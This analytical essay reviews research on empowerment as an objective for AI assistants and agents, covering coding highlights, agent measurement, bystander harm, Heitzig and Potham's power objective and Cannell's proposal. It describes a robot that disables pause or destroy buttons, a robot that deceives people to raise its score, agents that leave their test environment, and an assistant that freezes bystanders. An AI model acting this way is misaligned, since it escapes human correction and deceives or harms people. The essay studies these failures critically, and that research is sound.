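*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing whether the tokens a model rates as improbable are the ones that need a person's attention. Thirty programmers corrected code written by Codex, an early coding model. Highlighting the tokens to which Codex had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had edited helped participants work faster and make more targeted changes. In one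 example, the low-probability highlights marked a function's name, which was fine, and missed a 1 that should have been −1. Codex is old, and correcting a model's code differs from writing one's own. Still, the successful highlights came from observing nine people at work, and Empower is designed to do without that kind of feedback.

Some predictable lines of code also involve decisions about other people. Sign-up forms commonly have separate boxes for first and last names, but this doesn't work for people who have only one name. An assistant trained with Empower would write the code for both boxes, and the programmer might never think about the people it leaves out.

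Which code counts as ordinary depends on the programs used for training and on the model that scores them. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used competition problems, and that real-world code may need a more robust estimate of what people would write. A programmer in a field with unusual conventions would get suggestions that follow everyone else's conventions. Such suggestions may also change what people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people's essays were more likely to include topics that an autocomplete tool had suggested, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. It also cites earlier findings that AI suggestions make language more predictable. If the same happens with code, a later model would predict more of it and leave less of it to the programmer.

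The threshold determines how much the assistant takes over, and there is no theory for setting it. *AdaDec* (2025) reports that a fixed entropy threshold may not carry over from one model to another, because models spread their probabilities differently. A stronger model will also usually predict people better, so at the same threshold it would write longer stretches. A model that could predict a programmer perfectly would leave the programmer nothing to decide. But people can care about making a choice even when it is predictable, just as someone who has voted for the same party all their life still wants to cast the vote.

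### Measuring the empowerment of agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also measured how much empowerment language models have when they act on their own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* proposes this as a way to evaluate agents without writing a goal for every test. Its method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment much as the 2024 assistance method does, but for the agent's own actions.

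Text makes empowerment harder to estimate because many different sentences can describe the same state. EELMA uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The language model therefore partly determines which outcomes count as different. In the puzzle Tower of Hanoi, rewording the descriptions lowered the average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, although the disks and the agent's moves were the same. In a grid game, rewording made almost no difference.

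Song and colleagues then compared empowerment with performance on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic mock websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means that the two orders match exactly, but they tested only four models. On the fourth site, a shop, they found no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39, which was higher than for simpler measures of variety but too weak to rule out chance with 16 data points.

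The match also depends on how one scores performance. Song and colleagues discounted the score for tasks that took more steps. OpenAI's o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, but GPT-4o was quicker and had a better discounted score overall. It also had higher empowerment on all four sites. A user who cared only about completing tasks might rank o3 higher.

Song and colleagues expect empowerment to track success because of the 2024 theorem, which assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states. The grid game comes close to meeting this assumption because its goals were randomly chosen squares, but people's goals rarely do. The agents were also pursuing set goals while the researchers recorded them. EELMA doesn't use those goals as input, but they affect the behaviour it measures, so the same model could score differently on a different list of tasks.

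Two failures show that a model can have control without being useful. On the Reddit-like site, a Qwen model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, smaller models invented invalid commands and received various error messages. Because their actions affected what happened next, they scored higher on empowerment than a larger model.

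Indifference to goals is less of a problem if people use the measure as an alarm. In another test, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page and log in as a shop's administrator. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure is an estimation error. EELMA had no prior information that passwords matter. A person could use such a signal to decide which actions to check, without assuming that more control is better. Using it as a reward would be riskier, and Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent.

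## Whose empowerment counts: users, bystanders and populations

An assistant that gives its user more options can take options away from someone else. For example, it may clear boxes from the user's path by moving them in front of a neighbour's door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang and colleagues, measures how often this happens in a simulated world where an assistant helps one person and a bystander shares the space.

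### Harm to bystanders

Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving later steps less weight, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The theorem is about actions that raise the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does restores at most 0.5 bits, the bystander ends up with at least 1.5 bits less empowerment than with the reference assistant. This is little more than arithmetic, since the theorem assumes a limit on what might make up for the loss. But it shows that the harm depends on how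 often the assistant takes such actions, not on whether they are possible in the room.

The researchers then generated 400 layouts of walls, boxes and goals on a 5 by 5 grid. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goals. The researchers rewarded one kind of assistant for the user's empowerment and the other for the user's chance of reaching their goal. Yang and colleagues call the second kind goal inference, although their appendix describes an assistant that can observe the goal. Neither reward included the bystander. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts per row.

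| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two could not. A more capable assistant can make more use of whatever a layout offers, so its objective matters more.

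To explain the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that a wandering bystander interferes with an assistant pursuing the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander stops the interference. That assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random.

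That assumption comes from the estimate, not from empowerment itself. A person who cannot move adds no noise to the user's channel, so an exact calculation could well reward freezing a bystander who might get in the user's way. The 27% is therefore weak evidence that empowerment makes an assistant considerate, and it is only slightly lower than the 31% for assistants that could not freeze anyone.

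In one of the layouts with the most harm, an empowerment assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. In a third, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

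Whether the third case is a harm depends on which assistant is used as the reference. The bystander in the corner has lost nothing compared with having an assistant that does nothing, but has lost a lot compared with having one that moves boxes at random and so sometimes frees them by accident. By choosing the random assistant, Yang and colleagues count some failures to help as disempowerment. Someone who thinks a personal assistant only owes it to strangers not to interfere with them would choose the inactive assistant and get lower figures for disempowerment.

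A possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached their goal more often and the user less often.

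The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Suppose one arrangement gives the user 3 bits and the bystander 1, and another gives them 2 and 1.8. With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 4 bits to 3.8. The second scores higher if the bystander's bits count for more than 1.25 times the user's. People who pay for an assistant will probably want a lower weight for bystanders than their neighbours will.

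Equal weights also permit some ugly trades. Each doubling of a person's options adds 1 bit, so an assistant that maximised the sum would take away one person's last choice between two options if this slightly more than doubled the options of someone who already had a million.

### From one goal to long-term power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that restricts such trades. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by the same authors, revises the theory. Their AI, which they call the robot, serves a whole population and never estimates what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of the world, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how someone with each goal would behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of other people.

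The robot's objective has four stages:

C = 1 if the goal is met now, otherwise γ_h · E[C one step later]

I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C^ζ

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

L = −log₂ E[(sum over future steps t of γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

C, a person's capability to attain one goal, is their probability of success, now reduced for delay. If γ_h is 0.9, a goal they are certain to reach in three steps scores 0.9³, or 0.73. I is individual power, the same measure that ranked reachable goals above useless switches. P combines the power of everyone alive at one moment, and L combines all later moments and the uncertainty about them. The robot tends to choose actions that lead to a high L.

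Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. For example, they require that individual power stays the same when goals are relabelled or an unreachable goal is added, and that power in two unconnected parts of life adds up. They also require that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Only the formula for I, with ζ above 1, satisfies these axioms and a few technical conditions.

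At the first stage, several formulas satisfy the axioms, and the two researchers pick the simplest, which they consider more honest than adding axioms that would be hard to defend. The axioms also allow three kinds of formula for combining moments in time, one of which favours unequal distributions of power over time. The researchers choose the kind that favours steady power because they want that behaviour. They make a similar choice about uncertainty.

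Six numbers then remain open, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls normative parameters. A seventh, β_r, controls how strictly the robot maximises.

| Parameter | What a higher value does | Value in the 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Gives more credit for goals that take a long time | 0.99 |
| ζ | Favours a few reliable goals over many unreliable ones | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful people more | 1 |
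| γ_r | Gives people's power in the far future more weight | 0.99 |
| η | Favours steady power over ups and downs | 1.1 |
| ρ | Makes the robot avoid uncertainty about people's power | not yet a separate parameter |
| β_r | Makes the robot choose the best-scoring action more often | 5 |

The researchers keep β_r finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that strictly maximised it might push those aspects to bad values.

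Their case for setting ζ to 2 shows that mathematics can only partly settle such a number. With ζ at 2, complete control and complete helplessness are equally far from zero. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If the eight outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is log₂(8 × (1/8)²), or −3 bits. This symmetry is neat, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer one certain job offer to three 50% chances of one.

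### One person's last choice

The parameter ξ determines how much some people's gains can make up for others' losses. Suppose four people have 1 bit of power each, and ξ is 2. Each contributes 2^(−2), or 1/4, to the sum inside P, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If the robot then leaves one person with a single option, that person has 0 bits and contributes 2⁰, or 1. The other three still contribute something however powerful they become, so the sum is above 1 and P is below 0, even if each of them goes from two options to a thousand.

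This illustrates a corollary in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer other people can make up for one person's loss of that bit. The limit is one other person when ξ is 1, as in the 2025 experiment, and three when ξ is 2.

This protection fails when there are four other people. Five people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.25. If one drops to 0 bits and the other four rise above 2 bits each, the sum falls below 1.25, which the robot's objective counts as an improvement. With ξ at 2 and a million other people, a gain of about two millionths of a bit each is enough to outweigh one person's last choice. Protecting that choice against any gain to a million people would require a ξ of about 20, and the robot's decisions would then depend on hardly anyone except the least powerful.

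Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may seem to be "extreme desiderata", and defend them with the idea of minimal individual rights. But a right usually holds however many people would benefit from violating it. This protection can be outweighed if enough people would benefit, so it is much weaker in a city than in a household.

The formula for P also has the awkward consequence of penalizing population growth. One of the axioms is that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. With ξ at 1, one person with 3 bits gives a P of 3, and two people with 3 bits each give a P of 2. A robot that could influence how many people are born would have a reason to favor fewer births. The model's list of people is fixed, but the researchers expect population ethics problems to arise in very large settings.

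Every further moment also lowers L, because it adds to the sum inside L. For one person, with ξ, η and ρ at 1 and γ_r at 0.99, L is −3.64 if the person keeps 3 bits of power indefinitely. If the world ends now with the person at 0 bits, L is 0, which is better. The designer can avoid this result by modelling a dead person as someone who stays at 0 bits forever, which makes L −6.64. Heitzig and Potham do something similar in their examples of irreversible loss, but the formula does not require it.

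The robot's objective also depends on the order of aggregation, which combines people at each moment and then combines the moments. Suppose Ann has 2 bits of power and Bob has 0, and they either swap places every day or stay as they are for life. P is the same every day in both worlds, so the robot is indifferent between taking turns and lifelong subordination. An appendix describes the reverse order, which calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines people. Under that version, with ξ at 2 and η and ρ at 1, taking turns scores higher. The paper's reasons for combining people first are mostly pragmatic, such as that it gives a measure of everybody's power at the present moment.

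### How the robot would treat people

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective on a small grid where one simulated person was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, but a test with only one person can't show how the robot would balance people against each other. Heitzig and Potham support their other claims with small worked examples and, in some cases, informal argument. They also contrast their robot with one that maximises channel capacity, but they did not run that robot.

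One difference is how many options the robot offers. People make mistakes when choosing from a long menu, and because C is the probability of reaching a goal, those mistakes lower their power. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With 100 options, they pick the right one 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits of power when ζ is 2. With 19, they pick the right one 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits, the most the robot can give them. A channel-capacity maximiser would offer all 100, or more if it could, because 100 distinct options have a capacity of 6.64 bits. The ideal number depends heavily on ζ. If ζ were 1.5, the robot would offer 38 options.

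The robot also sometimes asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and γ_h is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.891 for each of the two things the person might want. If it asks once and starts again when the answers disagree, C rises to 0.964. A second question would lower C to 0.958 because of the extra delay. (The 2025 version counted less of the delay and so recommended asking twice.) According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a channel-capacity maximiser would have no reason to ask, because it ignores human mistakes.

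People also need to know what the robot will do. If it has two unlabelled buttons for two tasks, a person gets the task they want half the time and has −1 bit of power. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, the person has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow social norms for a similar reason. If people drive on the right and expect others to do so, a robot driving on the left would cause collisions and leave them less able to reach their goals. They say a simple channel-capacity maximiser would ignore such norms.

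#### Pausing and destroying the robot

A pause button adds to a person's power because it gives them another option, but the robot cannot help while it is paused. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calculates a case in which the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 units. The robot leaves the button working if it expects the person to press it with a probability below about 1 in 11 at each step, and otherwise disables it. By the same formula, with ξ and η set to 1, a robot that raised the person's power from 50 to 100 units would leave the button working only if that probability were below about 1 in 100.

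A destroy button is worse for the robot's objective because the loss is permanent. In the 2025 version, a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to the person pressing the destroy button at each step, it disables the button even if the person could reach nearly as many goals without the robot. At 0.1%, it leaves the button working only if the person could reach at least 92 goals alone.

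The robot tolerates shutdown more than an agent that maximises its own empowerment, which avoids any shutdown it can foresee. But the robot's decision depends on its own estimate of how much it helps. An AI that greatly overrated its usefulness would be the quickest to disable its pause button, and it would also be the AI people had the most reason to pause.

#### Deception and irreversible choices

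The robot may also mislead people about each other. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If both defect, each has a one-in-six chance.

Each person does best by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If their beliefs are accurate, one therefore cooperates and the other defects. The robot can raise its own measure, P, by convincing each of them that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and P rises from −3.32 to −1.83 when ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

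The two researchers suggest that the higher total might justify the deception. They also propose a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. The penalty would discourage lying, but someone has to decide how large it should be, and therefore how many bits of power honesty is worth.

Irreversible choices raise a different problem. In another example, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise reach 100 goals and γ_r is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the probability that they will take it is below about one in a million at each step. Most people would approve, but the same calculation applies to any choice that permanently closes off almost everything else. The robot would also withhold the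 means of taking lifelong vows from a would-be monk, and his sincerity would strengthen its reason to refuse because it would make him more likely to take the vows.

The objective also leaves out how much power the robot has. Suppose the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half the switches. It hands over the ones people can use and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time without giving anyone more power. It ends up controlling more of the world than the people it serves do. Something similar could happen if an AI did research only it could understand.

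The formula does not even guarantee equality. The robot splits resources evenly between two people when power rises in proportion to resources, or more slowly. But if power rises with the square of a person's share, and ξ is 1, the robot gives everything to one of them. The formula scores this higher because one person with everything has 1 bit of power, while two people with half each have 0.25 bits each.

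### Stating the value choices openly

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham do not claim that their objective avoids value judgements. They appeal to several moral theories to defend a duty to empower people, especially those with little power, and they state as axioms what they want the robot to prefer. They present this as an advantage, arguing that researchers in AI ethics and safety should debate whether AI systems ought to pursue human power at all, and that explicit axioms give that debate a formal basis.

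That is a good reply to the objection that the parameters are value-laden. Adding up two people's empowerment also involves a judgement about how to trade one person's options against the other's, but that judgement is easier to miss because both weights are 1. With an explicit ξ, a critic can work out who loses in which case and ask for a different number. The reply is weaker for choices that have no parameter, such as who is on the list of people, how finely the designer divides the goals, and whether the robot aggregates across people before it aggregates over time. The researchers warn that errors in the world model or the list of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

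A less ambitious use would be to measure human power without asking an AI to maximise it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in studying how an AI that gives advice can erode a person's control. It objects that a loss measured in empowerment does not show what people can still attain by their own standards, and it treats Heitzig and Potham's measures as possible alternatives. An auditor can compute such a measure with several values of ξ and report all the results, whereas an AI that maximises it has to act on a single value.

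The measure could also serve as a limit. In an appendix, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes an assistant that helps its user in the ordinary way but may not take an action if it expects people's combined power to fall below its present level in the long run. It could carry the user's boxes wherever the user liked, unless this left the neighbours with too little power. The limit would still need all the measure's parameters, and some situations might leave no permitted action. But mistakes in the measure would matter less because the assistant would not be trying to maximise it.

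## Whether more options serve what people want

Heitzig and Potham's limit would only stop an AI from leaving people with too little power. Jacob Cannell goes much further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), arguing that a very capable AI should make human empowerment its main aim and could then serve people's long-term values without knowing them in detail.

### Cannell's argument

Whatever someone wants to achieve over a very long time, they will do better if they are alive, healthy, rich, well informed and on good terms with others. Almost any long plan therefore begins with gaining options, a premise that Turner's theorems about power-seeking partly support. Cannell also assumes that an AI can estimate a person's options accurately enough for planning, and that it will have models of itself and of other people. He points out that a selfish AI would need the same abilities.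 To empower itself, it would predict many possible futures, find itself in each one and score how much it could do there. An altruistic AI could run the same search but score how much people could do. Cannell concludes that most technical objections to the altruistic AI apply equally to the selfish one that people worry about.

The two tasks are less alike than this suggests. A selfish AI that misjudges its own options will lose power, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. If an altruistic AI misjudges people's options or fails to count some people, those people suffer, but the AI's own score may still look fine.

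Cannell's last premise is about values. People's values change, and an error in modelling them grows with every century the model has to cover. He thinks that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so an AI that locked them in could do great harm. Empowerment, by contrast, is useful for nearly any values that people might come to have. He puts this as a claim about plans:

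best plan for Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ γᵗ V(wₜ), as γ approaches 1

Here wₜ is the world at time t, V is what the person values, P is the person's power, and γ is again the weight on each step relative to the one before. In other words, for a patient enough person, the best plan for gaining power is also the best plan for getting what they want.

Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year, and its owner can at any time spend all of it on a park that gives enjoyment in proportion to its cost every year from then on. Waiting another year multiplies the value of the plan by 1.05γ, where γ is the owner's yearly discount factor. If γ is 0.94, this is less than 1 and the owner should build the park now. If γ is 0.97, it is about 1.02, so waiting is always better and the park never gets built. An AI that maximised the owner's power would also keep the money, so it agrees with the patient owner, but only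 because that owner never gets to enjoy anything. If the fund stopped growing, the owner would build the park, while the AI would still keep the money.

### What "almost" means

Cannell accepts part of this. An agent that maximised someone's empowerment would never let them spend $100 on a good meal if the money could buy more options later. He therefore uses empowerment as a stand-in only for people's long-term wants, and proposes to learn their short-term wants separately, which he expects to be much easier. The "almost" in the title refers to this limit. He adds that many apparent exceptions trade one form of power for another. Dinner with friends, for example, turns money into social ties, but an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception.

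One commenter on the essay brought up the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell replied that the game is too short to test his claim, and that landing would be the most empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years afterward. That is a good answer for the lander, but the commenter also asked where the long term begins. An AI with too early a cutoff is short-sighted, and one with too late a cutoff tells people to hoard their money.

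The division also assumes that the wants that conflict with empowerment are mostly short-term ones, and some of the most important are not.

### Having a child

Myers and colleagues, who proved the theorem linking empowerment to reward, give the example of having a child, which many people want even though it closes off other options. Suppose a couple can live in 64 different ways without a child and 16 with one. While they are undecided, all 80 are open to them, which gives them 6.32 bits of empowerment. Ruling out a child lowers this to 6 bits, and having one lowers it to 4. An AI that maximised their empowerment would therefore pay for fertility treatment to keep the possibility open, but advise them every year not to have a child.

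Cannell says human values differ from empowerment mainly in sex and reproduction. He expects these to matter less once people become "uploads", minds that run on computers. He also says that an AI serving a narrow group of specific people might try to end reproduction, but that one serving humanity in general would be less likely to. Even if he is right on both points, the difference remains for anyone with a body who wants children. Raising a child also takes twenty years or more, so a model of short-term wants would not capture the desire to do it. Nor would it capture the desire for marriage or religious vows, where giving up the alternatives is part of what people value.

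### A considered wish to die

A commenter, JenniferRM, asked Cannell what such an AI would do if she decided, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, that she had had enough and wanted to die. Cannell replied that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would always oppose this, but that by then she might be so powerful that its opposition no longer mattered. Cannell added that an AI serving all of humanity might tolerate some deaths because they would hardly change humanity's total empowerment. JenniferRM answered that if she had to overpower the AI or bargain with it, the design had already failed.

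In a later reply to another critic, Cannell argued that preventing suicide is a sign that the objective works. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray has given him a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to step in if this happened, and even once suicidal he would probably accept a cure. More generally, Cannell thinks a wish to die comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would rather end the suffering than die if they could. He adds that most people don't want others to kill themselves.

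This defence is persuasive about Bob, and about many real people in a crisis. JenniferRM's case was different, because she described a long and happy life and a decision that did not result from anyone damaging her brain. To overrule her, Cannell has to assume that no such wish can be sound, or let other people's preferences outweigh hers. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. The defence also changes the argument by appealing to what Bob would want if he were well and what people would agree on after reflection, when the AI was supposed to manage without a theory of that kind.

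### Making people hungrier for power

An AI can raise someone's future options by giving them resources, or by changing them so that they never spend any. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compares changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some rivers end in a local pond, but a great many end in the same ocean, where the water's source can no longer be traced. Steiner thinks an AI that maximised empowerment would lead everyone to the same values, so that a saint and a sadist would both end up wanting power for its own sake.

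Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the same discussion. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, which would be good. It could also spend Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, which would be bad even though it would also make them more powerful from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes did not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases.

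Cannell gave several answers:

- A superhuman AI could earn money for people far more effectively than it could turn them into good earners.
- The AI has to preserve a person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering someone else.
- The AI has no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, because power serves them all. It might have a reason to make people more patient.

The first answer deals with earning, but the worry is mostly about spending. A woman who gets a million dollars a year from the AI and gives 90% of it to charity would keep ten times as much if the AI could talk her out of giving. Steiner replied to the second answer that a maximiser treats identity as a constraint and will change everything the constraint allows. The third answer fails for people whose long-term goals involve using up their power, such as the donor or the couple who want a child. Cannell writes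 in his own essay that using clever words to steer people towards greater future empowerment "seems like fairly low hanging fruit".

In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell gave a better answer, which was to set a date. An AI that maximised people's empowerment in 2048 would not care how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the problem he had raised. But the AI would still try to save every dollar until 2048, which is too late for someone who is 85 now. Cannell therefore suggested a rolling schedule, in which the AI would learn from people how patient to be and model their short-term wants. Each addition makes the proposal more sensible but also more dependent on knowing what people value. Byrnes suspects that with good enough additions the empowerment part would become unnecessary, or even harmful.

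### Power that people misuse or cannot use

People sometimes use power against their own interests. An AI that maximised a gambler's options would try to stop the gambling because gambling loses money, and Cannell expects it to encourage prudent management of wealth. But it would have no reason to stop a rich man from spending his life on feuds that made him miserable, as long as he stayed rich. The AI's goal is to prevent wasted options, which overlap only partly with what is bad for people.

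Some people also want less power than they could have. One commenter mentioned people who want others to have power too, who know that power would corrupt them, or who would rather not be able to destroy the sun with a typing error. The commenter also imagined an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box that scrambles their every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel from the person's actions to the world would have enormous capacity, but the person could not use it to get anything they wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure would not treat this capacity as power, because it counts the goals a person can actually reach.

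To count those goals, the AI needs a model of how people think. Cannell gives the example of a fairly short sequence of keystrokes that would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but that you have no way of working out. He concludes that realistic versions of empowerment have to account for what an agent can compute and plan. When another commenter asked what empowerment means for people without consistent preferences, he replied that the formula does not require them, since it can be calculated for anything that has outputs.

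That is true of the simple formula but not of the realistic versions. Suppose a man has lived in the same village all his life, although he could afford to move. If he stays because he is afraid of forms and airports, he has fewer real options than it seems, and help with the forms would empower him. If he stays because he loves the village, he already has the option to leave and doesn't want it. His behaviour may be the same in both cases, so an AI measuring his power must first decide which of his habits are limitations and which are preferences. This is much of the difficulty the argument was meant to avoid.

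### A life without challenges

One commenter who shared nearly all of Cannell's hopes for the future worried that if an AI hands people everything, they may have nothing left to strive for. The commenter compared this to video games, where barely winning under an absurdly hard condition feels much better than picking up a free item that makes the player invincible. In *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in players' accounts of feeling powerful or powerless in games. Powerless experiences were often unpleasant, but there were meaningful exceptions, including heroic victories after long periods of failure and defeats that players valued for their part in the story.

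A defender could reply that an offer of help adds an option, and that people can turn it down. This works for crosswords, where solvers can ignore the answers at the back of the book. It works less well when the challenge depends on having no way out. A climber followed by a rescue drone is safer and has more options, but may feel that the climb no longer counts. An AI that maximised options would never agree to withdraw the drone.

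### What two games show about people

Cannell also argues that the human drives for knowledge, status and even fun come mostly from a drive for something like empowerment. He calculates that a person reproduces roughly 100 billion "clock cycles" of the brain after birth (a hundred a second for 32 years), which is too far ahead for any brain to plan towards. He thinks people therefore evolved to pursue a nearer goal, which was approximately empowerment. If so, an AI that empowered people would also give them most of what they enjoy.

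*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can lead to, which is 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien".

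They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and tested how well two measures predicted the real choice. One was the expected empowerment of the result, and the other was how rarely the player had used the two elements before. They repeated this with two smaller games of their own. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had the same rules but meaningless names and scrambled pictures. A higher number in the table means the measure predicted choices more strongly.

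| Game | Players | Empowerment | Rarely used elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Much of the first figure may reflect players' wish to make something that works, because a failed combination opens no new options. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful ones, and failures with failures, the effect of empowerment fell to 0.08. That analysis used the game's true rules instead of a model of players' guesses, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The effect was still far too consistent to be chance. Players were also more likely to keep playing after they had made an element with many uses. The result for Tiny Pixels suggests that people pursue options only when they can guess where to find them.

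The study is good evidence that people look ahead to what a discovery will let them do next. It is much weaker evidence that they value options for their own sake, since someone who only wanted to collect as many elements as possible would make the same choices. Players also keep every element permanently, so they never have to choose between keeping options and using them, which is where the objections to Cannell apply.

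Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues' method did well. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated aim. They also trained AI agents for a million steps each, some with a reward for visiting varied states and others with a reward for novelty. Adults made more progress than either kind of agent. The researchers then calculated the variety of states each player visited (entropy), the novelty of what they tried (information gain) and their empowerment. All three were associated with greater progress in adults, but only entropy and empowerment were in children. The study's 2025 preprint reported no significant link between information gain and progress in people, so the link in adults seems to depend on the analysis.

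Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people may begin by looking for new things and later concentrate on control. But the link between empowerment and progress comes partly from how empowerment was measured. The researchers added up empowerment over all the states a player had experienced and gave low values to anything the player had not tried, so a player who did more would tend to score higher on both. The measure was also based largely on the player's inventory, which probably strengthened the link, as the same choice probably helped Ji and colleagues' agent. The study included no agent trained to seek empowerment, and the researchers note that it was small and that their measures depend on the state description.

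One of its side findings, however, suggests that people in these games may want particular things and gain options along the way. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", got further in the game (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and keen players may just talk more about their goals.

### Keeping options open when unsure

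A more modest position survives most of these objections. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several constraints on AI systems that affect what people come to want. One is that the less certain a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand the person's ability to shape their own future. This includes the ability to change their mind, so the system should not narrow people's beliefs and tastes while it is still unsure what they want.

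Such a default can be justified even if nobody values options for their own sake. Suppose an assistant can make an irreversible choice for someone now, with a probability p of choosing what they want. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the assistant waits until the person has decided, it is certain to get the right result, but the delay reduces the result's value by c. Waiting is better whenever p is less than 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the assistant should wait unless it is more than 90% sure.

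The default handles the earlier cases much better than maximisation does. Once a couple have made it clear that they want a child, the assistant has little doubt about their wishes and should help them. It would treat the monk's vows the same way. It could wait months before acting on a sudden wish to die, without refusing forever. It also has to consider what people lose by waiting, which is a lot for a woman of 42 who wants to become pregnant and may be nearly everything for a dying patient. But the assistant now has to estimate what people want and how sure it is, so this position gives up Cannell's hope of doing without a model of what people want.

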